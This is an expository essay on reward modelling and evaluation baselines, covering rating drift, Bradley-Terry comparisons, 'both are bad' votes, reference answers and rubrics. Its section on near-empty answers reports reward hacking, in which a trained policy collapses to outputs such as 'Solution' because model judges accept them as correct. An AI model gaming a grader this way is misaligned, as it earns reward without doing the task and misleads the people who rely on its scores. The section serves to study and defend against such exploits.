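Suppose three actions are worth 0, 5 and 10, and the trainer rates each one relative to what the learner usually does. The middle action gets +5 if the learner usually picks the worst action and −5 if it usually picks the best. Once the learner always picks the best action, its feedback falls to 0. An algorithm designed for such feedback can learn from it, because the trainer has already subtracted the baseline that policy-gradient methods otherwise subtract themselves. But one that treats feedback as a fixed measure of quality may abandon good behaviour once the praise stops.

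### Outcomes or missed opportunities?

Judges may also compare behaviour with the best that was possible. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) describes two short clips of a car. In the first, the car speeds towards a brick wall but hasn't hit it yet. In the second, it escapes a likely crash with only a scrape. If only what happens during the clips counts, the first is better because it contains no damage, but most people would presumably prefer the second.

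To capture this, the researchers use regret, which measures how much worse a clip leaves the car than the best possible driving would have. When actions have predictable results,

regret = best value possible at the start − (reward during the clip + best value possible at the end).

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) uses a simpler example, in which every step loses the learner one point, so two steps towards the goal score the same as two steps away from it. But two steps along the shortest route have a regret of 0, while two steps away have a regret of 4, because the learner must take two more steps to get back.

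Knox and colleagues collected 1,812 comparisons from 50 people who had learned a delivery game. Regret predicted their choices better than the sum of rewards did, with an average loss of 0.57 against 0.62 (guessing gives 0.69). These were head-to-head comparisons, so judges can still use another baseline of their own when they are shown two options.

The distinction matters less for chatbots when judges compare two complete answers to one prompt. Both answers start from the same prompt, so the one that leads to the better outcome also has the lower regret. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) likewise say in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* that the difference mostly disappears for single-step feedback, but they expect it to matter for longer tasks.

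Whether judges think about outcomes or regret could also matter when a developer compares ratings across prompts. If an illness has no good treatment, even the best possible medical answer may do little for the patient. A judge who thinks about outcomes might give it a 3, while one who thinks about regret might give it a 7. Clearer instructions may help. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that they could move people towards judging by outcomes or by regret by training them or, less reliably, by rewording the question. But when they trained people on one game and tested them on another, only the training on outcomes carried over.

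### Ratings collected over months

A model improves during training, so a judge who rates its answers for months will see better and better ones. Suppose the judge gives a 4 to an answer that matches the recent average quality, adds a point for each point of quality above that average, and subtracts one for each point below. Quality averages 2 in January and 5 in June.

| | True quality | Rating |
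|---|---|---|
| A good January answer | 3 | 5 |
| An average June answer | 5 | 4 |
| The January answer, rated again in June | 3 | 2 |

The average rating is 4 in both months, so the ratings don't show the improvement. A reward model trained on all the ratings together would also learn to score the January answer above the June one. Collecting more ratings in the same way would not correct this drift.

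Something like this may have happened in speech research. Google's Tacotron 2 system scored 4.53 out of 5 in its original 2018 paper, 4.20 in a 2020 study and 3.01 in a 2022 study. Cooper and Yamagishi warn that the tests differed in too many ways for a direct comparison, but suggest that being rated alongside better systems may have lowered its scores.

Rating some old answers again, mixed in with the new ones, reveals the problem. The January answer falls from 5 to 2, so adding 3 to June's ratings puts both months on the same scale. This correction fails if the gaps between the judge's ratings have also widened or narrowed. For example, when listeners heard older voices beside modern ones, a significant difference between two of the older voices also disappeared. Rating several old answers of different quality again is therefore better than rating just one, because it shows whether the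 gaps have changed.

Even a constant set of reference samples doesn't fully stabilise a scale. In another listening experiment that Cooper and Yamagishi describe, scores shifted with the mix of good and bad recordings although the reference samples stayed the same. Developers who want comparable ratings should therefore keep the mix of good and bad answers similar across batches, and record who rated each answer, when, and alongside which others. They can also have judges compare some January answers directly with June answers, since comparisons within each month avoid the shift in the scale but can't show how much the model has improved between months.

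## Can comparisons show that every answer on offer is bad?

Comparisons avoid the shifting scales of ratings partly because they leave out the overall level of quality. A judge who picks the better of two answers has not said whether either is any good. Under the Bradley-Terry model, more comparisons between answers to the same prompt will never settle the matter. To see why, add a number c(x), which may depend on the prompt x but not on the answer, to every reward for that prompt. Then

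[r(x, A) + c(x)] − [r(x, B) + c(x)] = r(x, A) − r(x, B).

The chance that A beats B depends only on this difference, so it stays the same.

Comparing two answers can't show that both are bad. Suppose one answer recommends five times the safe dose of a child's medicine and the other recommends ten times. For a different question, both answers are correct, but one is easier to follow. If judges prefer the better answer 73% of the time in each case, the data from the two pairs are identical. Rewards of 8 and 9 fit either pair, and so do −9 and −8, because the difference between the rewards is the same.

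Comparisons show which answer is better, but not whether any of them is good. A developer who samples 100 answers to a question about a drug dose and picks the one with the highest reward may therefore get the least dangerous of 100 wrong doses. A reward of 3 for an email and 1 for a spreadsheet also doesn't show that the email is better. A chatbot that should sometimes decline to answer needs a threshold for when to decline, and the comparisons alone don't provide one.

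Real reward models often do better than this, because one network scores every prompt. If it has learned from other pairs that answers with invented facts lose, it may give low scores to both answers when both contain invented facts. But part of the score may depend only on the prompt, such as a bonus for any question about medicine. That part never affects the training loss, so no comparison can correct it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, therefore warns against treating a reward model as an absolute measuring device.

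### When differences are enough

Someone who only wants to train a policy may reasonably ignore c(x), because training divides probability among answers to the same prompt. With the usual KL penalty, adding c(x) to the reward multiplies every answer's weight by the same factor, exp(c(x)/β), which cancels when the probabilities are scaled to add up to one.

This argument fails when someone compares a reward with a number that doesn't include the same constant, such as a fixed penalty for unfinished answers or a cut-off score. For example, if a developer keeps every answer that scores above 2 and trains a model to imitate them, the cut-off could let in bad answers to some prompts and exclude good answers to others.

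Comparison also fails when the best response is missing from the sample. If a policy gives eight answers to a parent's question about a dose and all eight are wrong, training favours the least dangerous one, although the policy should have told the parent to ask a pharmacist. If one of the eight answers had done that, comparing them would have been enough to favour it.

How good the answers are can matter even when the training formula ignores it. In *AIR*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a language model rate answers from 0 to 9 and built pairs from the ratings. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs without a separate reward model. DPO uses only which answer won, so it treats a 9 against a 7 the same as a 3 against a 1. But when the researchers matched the rating gaps, a model trained on pairs whose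 winner was rated at least 8 scored an average of 9.35 points higher across benchmarks, on a 100-point scale, than one trained on pairs whose winner was rated 6 or less.

One plausible reason is that a competent model already avoids most of the faults that separate a 3 from a 1. But the ratings came from an AI judge, and a two-point gap may not reflect the same improvement at both ends of its scale. The practical gain is also smaller than 9.35 points suggests. When He and colleagues added a preference for high-scoring pairs to a recipe that already selected moderate gaps, the average rose by only 1.4 points, from 42.6 to 44.0. They needed ratings to find the high-scoring pairs, since comparisons would not have identified them.

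### Letting judges reject every answer

Economists who study shopping face a similar problem, and they solve it by recording when people buy nothing. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, apply this idea to reward models. Their judges can pick one of the answers or reject them all, which is called the outside option. If rejecting has a reward of 0 and the J answers have rewards R₁ to R_J, then

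P(choose answer i) = exp(R_i) / (1 + exp(R₁) + … + exp(R_J)),

P(reject all) = 1 / (1 + exp(R₁) + … + exp(R_J)).

The two pairs below have the same gap, so their Bradley-Terry probabilities are identical, but judges reject them at very different rates.

| Rewards | Choose the worse answer | Choose the better answer | Reject both |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 and −1 | 9% | 24% | 67% |
| 1 and 2 | 24% | 67% | 9% |

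An answer's reward is now the logarithm of a ratio: how often judges choose that answer divided by how often they reject everything. This fixes the reward's additive constant for each prompt. A reward of zero means that judges find the answer just about acceptable for that prompt. Zero still doesn't represent the same quality on every prompt, because judges may demand more of a factual answer than of a poem.

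The formula predicts a lower chance of rejection as answers are added, even if they are nearly identical. If a judge sees one answer with a reward of 0, the predicted chance of rejection is 50%. With two near-identical copies it is 33%, and with 32 copies it is 3%, though a judge who dislikes the answer would presumably dislike all 32. Duplicates cause the same problem in other choices from a list. Rho and Lee consider it tolerable for their purpose, and it probably is with only two answers per judgment.

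The researchers tested the method on film reviews. A small language model with 270 million parameters learned to write positive reviews, then continued the openings of negative ones. A sentiment classifier scored each continuation from −1 to 1, and anything below 0 counted as unacceptable. To imitate judges, they added random noise to the scores of two continuations and to the outside option's score of 0, and recorded whichever was highest. They trained the reward model on 10,000 of these choices.

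Sampling more answers raised the average quality of the one selected. But the number of unacceptable answers that the reward model scored above zero also rose, from 104 with one sample to 210 with 32. Part of the cause is chance, as with the best of 27 variants on Arena. When a prompt is hard, there may also be no good answer to outscore a bad one that happened to score high.

Rho and Lee therefore raise the threshold as the number of samples grows. Let F(t) be the share of answers to hard prompts that score t or less. For N samples they choose the threshold t that satisfies

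F(t)^N = F(0).

If 95% of these answers score below zero, a single answer has a 5% chance of passing a threshold of zero, but the best of 32 has an 81% chance. Raising the threshold to the 99.8th percentile of scores lowers the chance for the best of 32 to about 5%.

In the main test, the model wrote 16 answers and stopped if the best scored above 0.60. Otherwise it wrote 16 more, and the system accepted the best of all 32 only if it scored above 0.75. The table compares this method with two others that kept the threshold at zero. Each method was tested on 2,000 cases.

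| | 32 answers at once, threshold 0 | Two batches of 16, threshold 0 | Two batches of 16, raised thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad answers accepted | 210 | 225 | 63 |
| Good answers accepted | 1,539 | 1,510 | 1,053 |
| Good answers withheld | 74 | 73 | 548 |

Raising the thresholds cut accepted failures by 70%, but it also rejected 486 good answers while stopping 147 bad ones, or about three good answers for each bad one. That could be worthwhile for medical advice but not for film reviews. The batches did not prevent failures, though with a threshold of zero they cut the time taken by 22% by stopping early.

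All three methods used a reward model trained with the outside option, so the 70% measures the benefit of a stricter threshold. The experiment did not include an ordinary Bradley-Terry model for comparison. The simulated judges also followed the assumed formula exactly and had the same threshold for every prompt. The method was designed for human judges whose standards vary from prompt to prompt, and the test doesn't show how well it works with them.

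### Votes that both answers are bad

Several projects already let people reject both answers, but these projects often discard that information. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a public NVIDIA dataset of more than 40,000 comparisons. Three to five people judged each pair, and each person could choose one of six grades of preference or "Neither response is valid". If even one person chose "Neither response is valid", the researchers removed the pair.

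This is a sensible way to clean data for a model that can only learn differences, but it removes the clearest examples of two bad answers. It also removes more of the pairs that have more judges. If each judge independently has a 10% chance of choosing the label, a pair with three judges has a 27% chance of removal and a pair with five has a 41% chance.

Arena's voters can also choose "both are bad", and they did so in about 17% of votes between May 2023 and August 2024. The leaderboard calculation keeps these votes but treats them like ties, as does *RSI Arena* (2026), which follows Arena's method. So a "both are bad" vote on two useless answers has the same effect on the ratings as a tie between two excellent ones.

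Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, found a way to use the votes. They trained a network to read a prompt and predict a score for each model on it. One version includes an imaginary "bad" model with a score of zero, so that

P(both bad) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)).

This is the same as the outside-option formula for two answers, and the model has a separate term for ordinary ties. A system that used these scores to send each prompt to the most suitable language model reached first place on Arena in January 2025. That success doesn't test the zero point, because finding the highest score for a prompt requires only the differences between scores.

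Voters' standards also change, which shifts the zero point. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million Arena votes on pairs of unchanged models. For a given pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.7 percentage points a month. In fourteen pairs with many votes in both 2023 and 2024, it rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. Given that second increase, the formula above would lower the scores of two equally good models by about 0.5 each, or nearly 90 Elo points, although neither model had changed.

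Harder prompts don't seem to explain the trend, which was still 1.3 points a month for easy English prompts. Individual voters also became harsher over time, and voters who arrived later were harsher from their first recorded vote. The most likely explanation is that people had got used to better models, though it's unclear from the data whether they demanded more or just noticed more mistakes.

From January to August 2024, "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points, while the stronger model's share of decisive votes on the same pairs showed no trend. An outside option like "both are bad" is therefore also a comparison baseline. Voters compare the answers with a standard they remember, and that standard tends to drift just as it does in ratings.

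Chen and colleagues show that developers can remove most of this drift. For each of 18 unchanged models, they estimated the monthly change from pairs that did not include the model, then subtracted it from the model's own results. This reduced the average trend from 1.4 points a month to 0.2. They also suggest asking every judge separately which answer is better and whether each is acceptable, so that a judge who dislikes both answers still records a preference. Developers may not always want to remove the drift, since a company that wants satisfied customers should care about its customers' current standards.

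### Labels for single answers and tests with ties

Another remedy is to label answers one at a time as good or bad. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization*, introduced a training method for such labels called KTO, after Kahneman and Tversky. For each answer it calculates

r = log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)),

which is positive if training has made the answer more probable. It then compares r with a reference point z, the average of r over the policy's own answers. Training raises σ(β(r − z)) for good answers and σ(β(z − r)) for bad ones, where σ is the logistic curve.

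KTO's reference point measures how far the policy has moved from the reference policy. It isn't a threshold for acceptable quality, so the information about quality comes from the labels. If both answers to a prompt are bad, a pairwise method would still favour one over the other. With KTO, a developer can label both as bad and training will push down the probability of both, although this doesn't reveal a better answer if nobody has written one.

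Developers can also use KTO on comparison data by labelling every winner as good and every loser as bad, but then the labels once again can't show when both answers are bad. Rho and Lee object that winning only shows that an answer is better than its rival, so if both answers recommend an overdose, the one with the smaller dose would count as good.

A test of reward models, like the training data, can miss whether every answer is bad. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) includes a ties test, which uses questions with several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A good reward model should score every correct answer above every wrong one, and the gap between correct and wrong answers should be larger than the spread among the correct ones. The test is a useful check against arbitrary preferences between equally good answers, but it cannot show whether a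 reward model has a meaningful zero. A model that gives red, blue and brown scores of 5, 4.6 and 1 does well, and a model that gives them −95, −95.4 and −99 does just as well.

### Abstaining as a rival answer

If "I can't answer this from the documents provided" is one of the candidates, an ordinary comparison can show that the other answer is worse than no answer. Both answers have the same prompt, so the unknown constant cancels. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) made such comparisons from 100 questions on criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria, each with ten passages of legal text. In half the versions, they removed the passage that contained the answer, along with others on the same topic, and counted abstaining as better than attempting an answer. They counted attempting an answer as better when the right passage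 was there.

Existing reward models did badly on a similar test with general questions. When the documents did not contain the answer, Skywork-Reward-8B preferred abstention in only 2% of pairs, far below the 50% expected from guessing. Ministral-8B, a general language model used as a judge, did so in 30%. Training on legal and general comparisons raised Ministral-8B's figure to 78%. Its accuracy on answerable questions also rose, from 74% to 93%, so it had not simply learned to favour abstention.

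The legal data first needed a correction for length. When the documents did not contain the answer, abstentions averaged 12 tokens (words or parts of words) and attempted answers averaged 104, so a model could learn to prefer short texts without checking the documents. Rewriting the answers to have more similar lengths improved the results considerably. AI judges supplied the labels, and Franzone and colleagues tested only whether models preferred the right answer in a pair, not whether a chatbot trained with these rewards would abstain at the right times.

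A developer could use such a reward model to score a standard abstention alongside the candidate answers to each prompt, then withhold any answer that scores lower than the abstention. The abstention's score sets the threshold for that prompt, so the method needs no absolute scale. But the model must have learned from many comparisons with abstentions, because without them the method could work very badly, as Skywork's 2% shows.

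AI judges may also need training to reject every option when all are bad. Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, gave four models puzzles about matching people with partners or houses, along with several proposed solutions and "none of the above". The models, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, never chose "none of the above" when one of the solutions was valid, but chose it too rarely when none was. These puzzles are quite unlike judging a chatbot's answers, and newer models may do better. Still, a developer who gives an AI judge a "both are bad" option should first test the judge on pairs of answers known to be bad.

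## What does grading against a reference answer reward?

A reference answer gives the judge a standard for each prompt, which the judge lacks when it only compares two candidates. If the reference contains the right dose of a child's medicine, the judge can fail both an answer that recommends five times that dose and one that recommends ten times. But grading can go wrong when the reference contains a mistake, leaves something out or is worse than the answer being graded. How badly it goes wrong depends on how the judge uses the reference.

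### A key, a model or a rival

A judge can use a reference as an answer key, as a model of quality that answers should resemble, or as a baseline they should beat. Suppose someone asks how long to boil an egg for a firm yolk, and the reference is "Boil it for ten minutes." A better answer is "Boil it for ten minutes, then put it in cold water so it stops cooking." A wrong answer is "Boil it for two minutes."

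| Use of the reference | Copy of the reference | Better answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key | Correct | Correct | Incorrect |
| Model to resemble (word overlap) | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Rival | Tie | Win | Loss |

The middle row uses ROUGE-L, a common measure of word overlap. It finds the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order. If P is that series' share of the answer and R is its share of the reference, then

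score = 2 · P · R / (P + R).

The better answer contains all five words of the reference, so R is 1, but those words make up only a third of its 15 words. The wrong answer shares four words out of five with the reference.

When the reference is used as an answer key, an answer earns no credit for mentioning the cold water, and the overlap score penalises the mention so heavily that the wrong answer scores higher. Comparing the answer with the reference as a competing answer rewards the improvement, but a poor reference is then easy to beat.

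Under the grading rules in *Judging the Judges* (2024), if the reference answer is "December 20", graders should accept "December 20, in Paris" as long as the extra detail is true, and reject "December". All correct answers get the same mark, so once a policy reliably gives correct answers, a reward based on these marks can't teach it to explain them better.

Some methods treat the reference as something between an answer key and a model answer. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) has a language model compare the answer with the reference twice, in different orders. Each time, the judge gives 4 points for exact alignment, 2 for partial alignment and 0 for none. The final score is the average divided by 4, so a 4 and a 2 give 0.75. A judge that takes "exact" literally might give the better egg answer a 2.

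### What translation researchers found

Researchers in machine translation ran into this problem early, because most sentences have many good translations. They often showed judges a human translation instead of the original text, so the judges didn't need to know both languages.

Fomicheva and Specia (2016), in *Reference Bias in Monolingual Machine Translation Evaluation*, tested whether the choice of human reference translation affects the scores judges give. Twenty English speakers rated the same 100 Chinese-to-English machine translations from 1 to 5 on how much of the reference's meaning they expressed. The judges were split into four groups of five, and each group had references by a different team of professional translators. The groups' average scores ranged from 1.98 to 2.74.

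Raters gave the machine translation "But all this is beyond the control of you" an average score of 3.4 when their reference was "But all this is beyond your control", and 2.0 when it was "However, you cannot choose yourself". The second group may have been following the instructions correctly, since someone who can't read the Chinese can't tell that both sentences translate the same original. The researchers chose sentences whose similarity to the four references varied a lot, so the effect on ordinary sentences is probably smaller.

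A year later, *Further Investigation into Reference Bias in Monolingual Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Ma, Graham and colleagues, 2017) found errors in the original statistics. The original conclusion relied on judges agreeing slightly more often when they had the same reference, but after corrections the margins of error overlapped. Ma and colleagues also pointed out that two judges with the same reference could differ by 0.97 points on average, more than the 0.76-point gap between the highest and lowest groups. This argument is weaker, because averages over five judges should vary less than single judges' averages. Given the spread within the groups, chance alone would typically separate the highest and lowest of four group averages by only about 0.3 points.

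In their own, more informative experiment, professional translators corrected each machine translation without seeing the reference. This produced a new reference that should differ from the machine translation only where the machine had made a mistake. Online workers then rated the machine translations against the ordinary reference and, separately, against the corrected version. The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.89 for Chinese to English and 0.85 for English to Spanish. BLEU, a widely used automatic measure of word overlap, correlated with the ratings against corrected versions at only 0.40 and 0.59.

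People therefore seem fairly good at ignoring differences in wording, while overlap measures penalize them. But people do mark a translation down when the reference means something different. One of the few translations that scored much worse against the ordinary reference was the Spanish for "A straightforward man". The machine wrote "sencillo" (plain) where the reference had "sincero" (sincere), and Ma and colleagues considered both correct.

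Better references improve automatic measures. Freitag, Grangier and Caswell (2020) found that typical references cluster around "translationese", the stiff wording common in translations. When they had linguists paraphrase the references, automatic scores agreed better with human judgments of English-to-German systems.

Since then, machine translation has become so good that the reference is often not the best translation available. In the main annual evaluation campaign, human translations reached the top group for only six of 15 language pairs (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*). The organisers could discover this because they entered the human translations alongside the systems. If judges had used the human translations as the standard, no system could have beaten them.

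Evaluation campaigns have therefore moved towards asking bilingual professionals to judge translations against the source text. For most languages, Kocmi and colleagues had annotators mark the errors in a passage and then score it. WMT (2026), the conference that runs the campaign, uses a newer version of this method, called cESA, to collect the human scores against which it tests automatic measures. The title of this year's main findings paper, listed on Machine Translate's *WMT26* page, calls the human evaluation "contrastive", which suggests that annotators now compare translations with each other.

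References are still useful in automatic scoring, though WMT now treats them as optional. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, 2025) reports that large language models were good at ranking whole systems, but older measures with access to a reference did better on individual passages.

### Giving a model judge the answer

A different weakness of model judges is that they may not have the right answer. When Zheng and colleagues introduced the MT-Bench questions in 2023, their judge often accepted wrong solutions to maths problems. They then had the judge solve each problem first and grade with its own solution as a reference. This reduced its failure rate on ten maths questions from 70% to 15%.

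A judge's own solution helps only if it is right. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) checked the 40 references that came with MT-Bench's maths and reasoning questions and found 15 that were wrong or inconsistent. One question asks for the area of a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3). Because of a dropped minus sign, the reference places the three points on a line and gives the area as 0. The correct area is 3, so a judge that follows this reference will mark every correct answer wrong.

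The researchers corrected these references and added 160 business and finance questions with references written by human experts. Six models answered all 200 questions, and three analysts graded each answer. Five of the models then acted as judges. One task was to pick the correct answer from a pair in which the other was wrong. The table shows how well GPT-4o's choices agreed with the analysts' grades, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

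| Reference shown to GPT-4o | All questions | Questions it had answered correctly | Questions it had answered incorrectly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.28 |
| Its own answer | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.14 |
| Written by a person | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.80 |

Showing GPT-4o its own answers improved its overall agreement, but not its agreement on the questions it had got wrong. Agreement on those questions fell from 0.28 to 0.14, which could be chance, but the gap between 0.14 and 0.80 is far too large to be chance. A developer who looked only at the overall figure would conclude that the judge's own references work reasonably well and miss that they fail on the hardest questions.

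A reference's correctness seems to matter more than who wrote it. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, the judges' agreement with the analysts was 0.69 with human references and 0.61 with GPT-4o answers that people had checked, which was not a significant difference. Agreement was 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with references the researchers had edited to be wrong. It was 0.50 with a reference taken from a different question, so such references did no harm overall. The judges were misled mainly when the reference looked relevant, whereas people's estimates can shift even towards a number they know to be random.

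The benefit of human references may be somewhat overstated, because the analysts saw the same references while grading. If a reference left out a valid alternative, analysts and judges could both have marked that alternative wrong, which would count as agreement. This is less of a concern here because the researchers wrote the finance questions to have one clear answer. Krumdick and colleagues conclude that a weak judge with good references beats a strong one without them. This held for grading single answers, where Qwen 2.5 7B scored 0.63 with human references and GPT-4o scored 0.52 with its own. But when the judges compared pairs of answers, GPT-4o scored higher, 0.64 to 0.56.

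References can also reduce a judge's tendency to favour its own answers. *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024) reports that judges with references showed little of this bias and could correctly grade answers to questions they had failed to answer themselves. But Krumdick and colleagues found that the bias grew when the judge had written the reference itself.

With good references, most remaining errors are rejections of acceptable answers. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) compared a model judge with people who had the official answers to questions about statute law. The judge rejected about 15% of the answers that people accepted, but accepted only about 3% of those that people rejected. Some of the rejected answers were accurate but less specific than the reference. People disagree about such cases too, since these answers would also be rejected under the rules in *Judging the Judges*.

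Using several judges won't fix this if they all grade against the same reference. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) points out that averaging cannot remove an error the judges share, such as low scores for correct answers that the references omit. Adding references works better, provided an answer needs to match only one of them.

### Near-empty answers that pass

Developers also use reference answers to train models on problems with definite solutions. A judge receives the question, the reference and the policy's response, and the policy gets a reward of 1 if the judge decides the response matches the reference and 0 if not. Model judges are more flexible than fixed rules. On the VerifyBench benchmark, a rule-based checker was right 67% of the time, compared with 96% for OpenAI's o1.

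*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run that collapsed because the judge, Qwen2.5-72B, kept accepting responses that contained no answer as matches for the reference. The policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and consisted only of openings such as "Solution" or "Thought process:".

The researchers then tried ten near-empty responses, including a blank space, a colon and the word "Solution" in four languages, on five sets of questions. The table shows how often some of the judges accepted them, and how well the judges agreed with people (again measured by kappa) on a separate set of ordinary responses.

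| Judge | Average acceptance | Highest for any response and dataset | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 81% | 95% | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 67% | 91% | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 54% | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 13% | 31% | 0.80 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12% | 58% | – |
| o1 | 6% | 37% | – |

Qwen2.5 72B agreed well with people on ordinary responses but accepted two-thirds of the near-empty ones. A normal test would miss this flaw because it contains hardly any one-word responses. Training is more likely to expose it, since the policy tries many responses and repeats whatever earns a reward.

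How much a policy gains by writing an empty answer instead of solving the problem depends on how hard the problems are for it. On primary-school maths, Qwen2.5 72B accepted "Solution" as a correct answer 90% of the time, so a policy that always wrote it would earn an average reward of 0.90, compared with 0.70 for a policy that solved 70% of the problems. GPT-4o accepted "Let's solve this problem step by step." for only 15% of competition problems, but a policy that can solve 5% of them would still earn three times as much by always writing that sentence.

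Asking judges to reason first and taking a majority vote of five verdicts was an unreliable defence. It lowered the average acceptance rate from 67% to 51% for Qwen2.5 72B but raised it from 13% to 40% for Qwen2.5 7B. Hiding the question from the judge worked much better for maths, cutting the larger model's rate from 88% to zero on the primary-school problems. This may be because a judge that sees the question starts to solve it, then compares the reference with its own solution rather than with the response. On the two sets of general questions, the same judge's rate fell from 51% to 5% on one but only from 62% to 50% on the other. Judges may need to see such questions to tell whether two answers mean the same thing.

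Further training was the best remedy. Zhao and colleagues took the first sentence of each of 20,000 model-written solutions, labelled these sentences as failures, and added them to 160,000 ordinary examples. A 7-billion-parameter judge trained on the combined set accepted 0.1% of the near-empty responses on average, although none of the ten was in its training data. Its agreement with people was 0.90, so it had not just learned to reject more answers. All these judges date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do better. A developer can check a judge by sending it a few hundred empty responses before using it in training.

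### Rewards for resembling the reference

Explanations and stories have no single correct answer, so developers sometimes reward a model for writing answers that resemble a reference answer. *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (Li, Chang and colleagues, 2025) compared several such rewards by training two small Qwen2.5 models with GRPO on about 30,000 prompts with reference answers. GPT-4 then rated the models' answers to new prompts from 1 to 5.

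| Training | 1.5-billion-parameter model | 3-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 3.21 | 3.59 |
| Rewarded for word overlap (ROUGE-L) | 2.62 | 3.37 |
| Rewarded for similar meaning (BERTScore) | 2.47 | 3.49 |
| Rewarded by PrefBERT | 3.74 | 3.98 |
| Rewarded by a model that sees no reference | 3.79 | 3.99 |
| Imitating the references directly | 2.57 | 2.59 |

Rewarding overlap with the reference or similarity in meaning left both models worse than they were before this training. The most likely reason is that the references were worse than what the models could already write. Some were Reddit posts, and others came from text-davinci-003, a model from 2022. The low scores for direct imitation support this explanation, though GPT-4's judgments may also favor the style of newer models.

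PrefBERT used the same references but improved both models. It is a small network that reads the reference and the answer together and predicts a quality rating. Li and colleagues trained it on 19,000 answers rated from 1 to 5, so it could learn which departures from a reference matter. But it isn't given the question, so if an answer covers a part of the question that the reference ignored, PrefBERT has little basis for telling a useful addition from a digression. A fluent answer with one wrong date might also score well, because it would closely resemble good answers in the training data.

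A reward model given no references did equally well, so the experiment doesn't show that references are necessary for this kind of task. But that model had 20 times as many parameters, and the researchers found that it encouraged long-winded answers, which may have raised GPT-4's ratings.

Resemblance is also a poor way to choose between a right and a wrong answer. When Krumdick and colleagues picked whichever answer was more similar to the human reference, agreement with the analysts was 0.02 for BLEU, 0.26 for ROUGE and 0.38 for the best of three methods that compare meaning. With the same references, agreement for the model judges ranged from 0.50 to 0.87.

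### Rubrics written from a reference

A rubric is a list of criteria, each worth a number of points. Developers can write one by listing what makes a reference answer good. An answer's score is usually the points it earns divided by the points available. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) notes that model judges already grade health answers against criteria written by experts.

Suppose a parent asks how to treat a child's fever, and a doctor's reference yields these criteria:

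| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Gives the right dose of paracetamol for the child's weight | 4 |
| Lists signs that mean the child should see a doctor | 3 |
| States how long to wait between doses | 2 |
| Recommends plenty to drink | 1 |

An answer that covers everything except drinks gets 0.9. It doesn't have to sound like the reference, which avoids the main fault of overlap scores. The score also gives more detailed feedback than a key, which would only pass or fail the whole answer.

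But the rubric omits whatever the reference omits. A better answer might also warn the parent to check whether the child has already had a cold remedy containing paracetamol. That warning could prevent an overdose, yet it adds nothing to the score. If training also favours short answers, the policy may learn to leave such warnings out.

A bad answer can get full marks too. It could meet all four criteria and also suggest aspirin, which can cause a rare but dangerous illness in children. Reference answers rarely mention the mistakes they avoid, so a rubric based on one may have no criterion for those mistakes. A 10-point penalty for recommending an unsafe drug would reduce this answer's score to zero, but someone has to anticipate the mistake to include the penalty.

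A rubric can't correct a false reference either. If it were based on the faulty triangle solution, it might include points for stating that the corners lie on a line, and the judges would all apply it consistently. Consistent scores are generally weak evidence of quality. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* cites a study in which two small judges gave highly repeatable scores that correlated only weakly with human ratings.

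Developers can look for these gaps during training by having experts compare the highest-scoring answers with the reference. If an answer is better than the reference, the experts can add a criterion for whatever makes it better. If it is worse despite full marks, they can add a penalty for whatever is wrong with it.

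## What happens when a model is trained to beat a baseline?

During training, a policy changes in response to its baseline, whereas a benchmark's baseline only has to distinguish between finished models. The policy usually starts out equal to the baseline and then surpasses it. What it learns after that depends on whether the baseline stays the same, improves along with the policy, or adapts to exploit the policy's weaknesses.

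### Beating the starting model

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, train a policy to beat fixed answers. A frozen copy of the starting model writes M answers to each prompt, and a reward model scores them. When the policy writes an answer that scores r, it receives

reward = (1/M) · Σ σ(r − r_ref),

where σ is the logistic curve and the sum runs over the scores r_ref of the M fixed answers. By the Bradley-Terry formula, each term is the probability that the new answer beats one of the fixed answers, at least according to the reward model. The researchers therefore call the method "preference as reward", or PAR.

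The slope of the logistic curve shows how much a small improvement is worth:

slope = σ(d) · (1 − σ(d)),

where d is the policy's lead over the fixed answer. When the two are level, the slope is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. When the policy is 4 points ahead, it is 0.982 × 0.018, or about 0.018, which is 14 times smaller.

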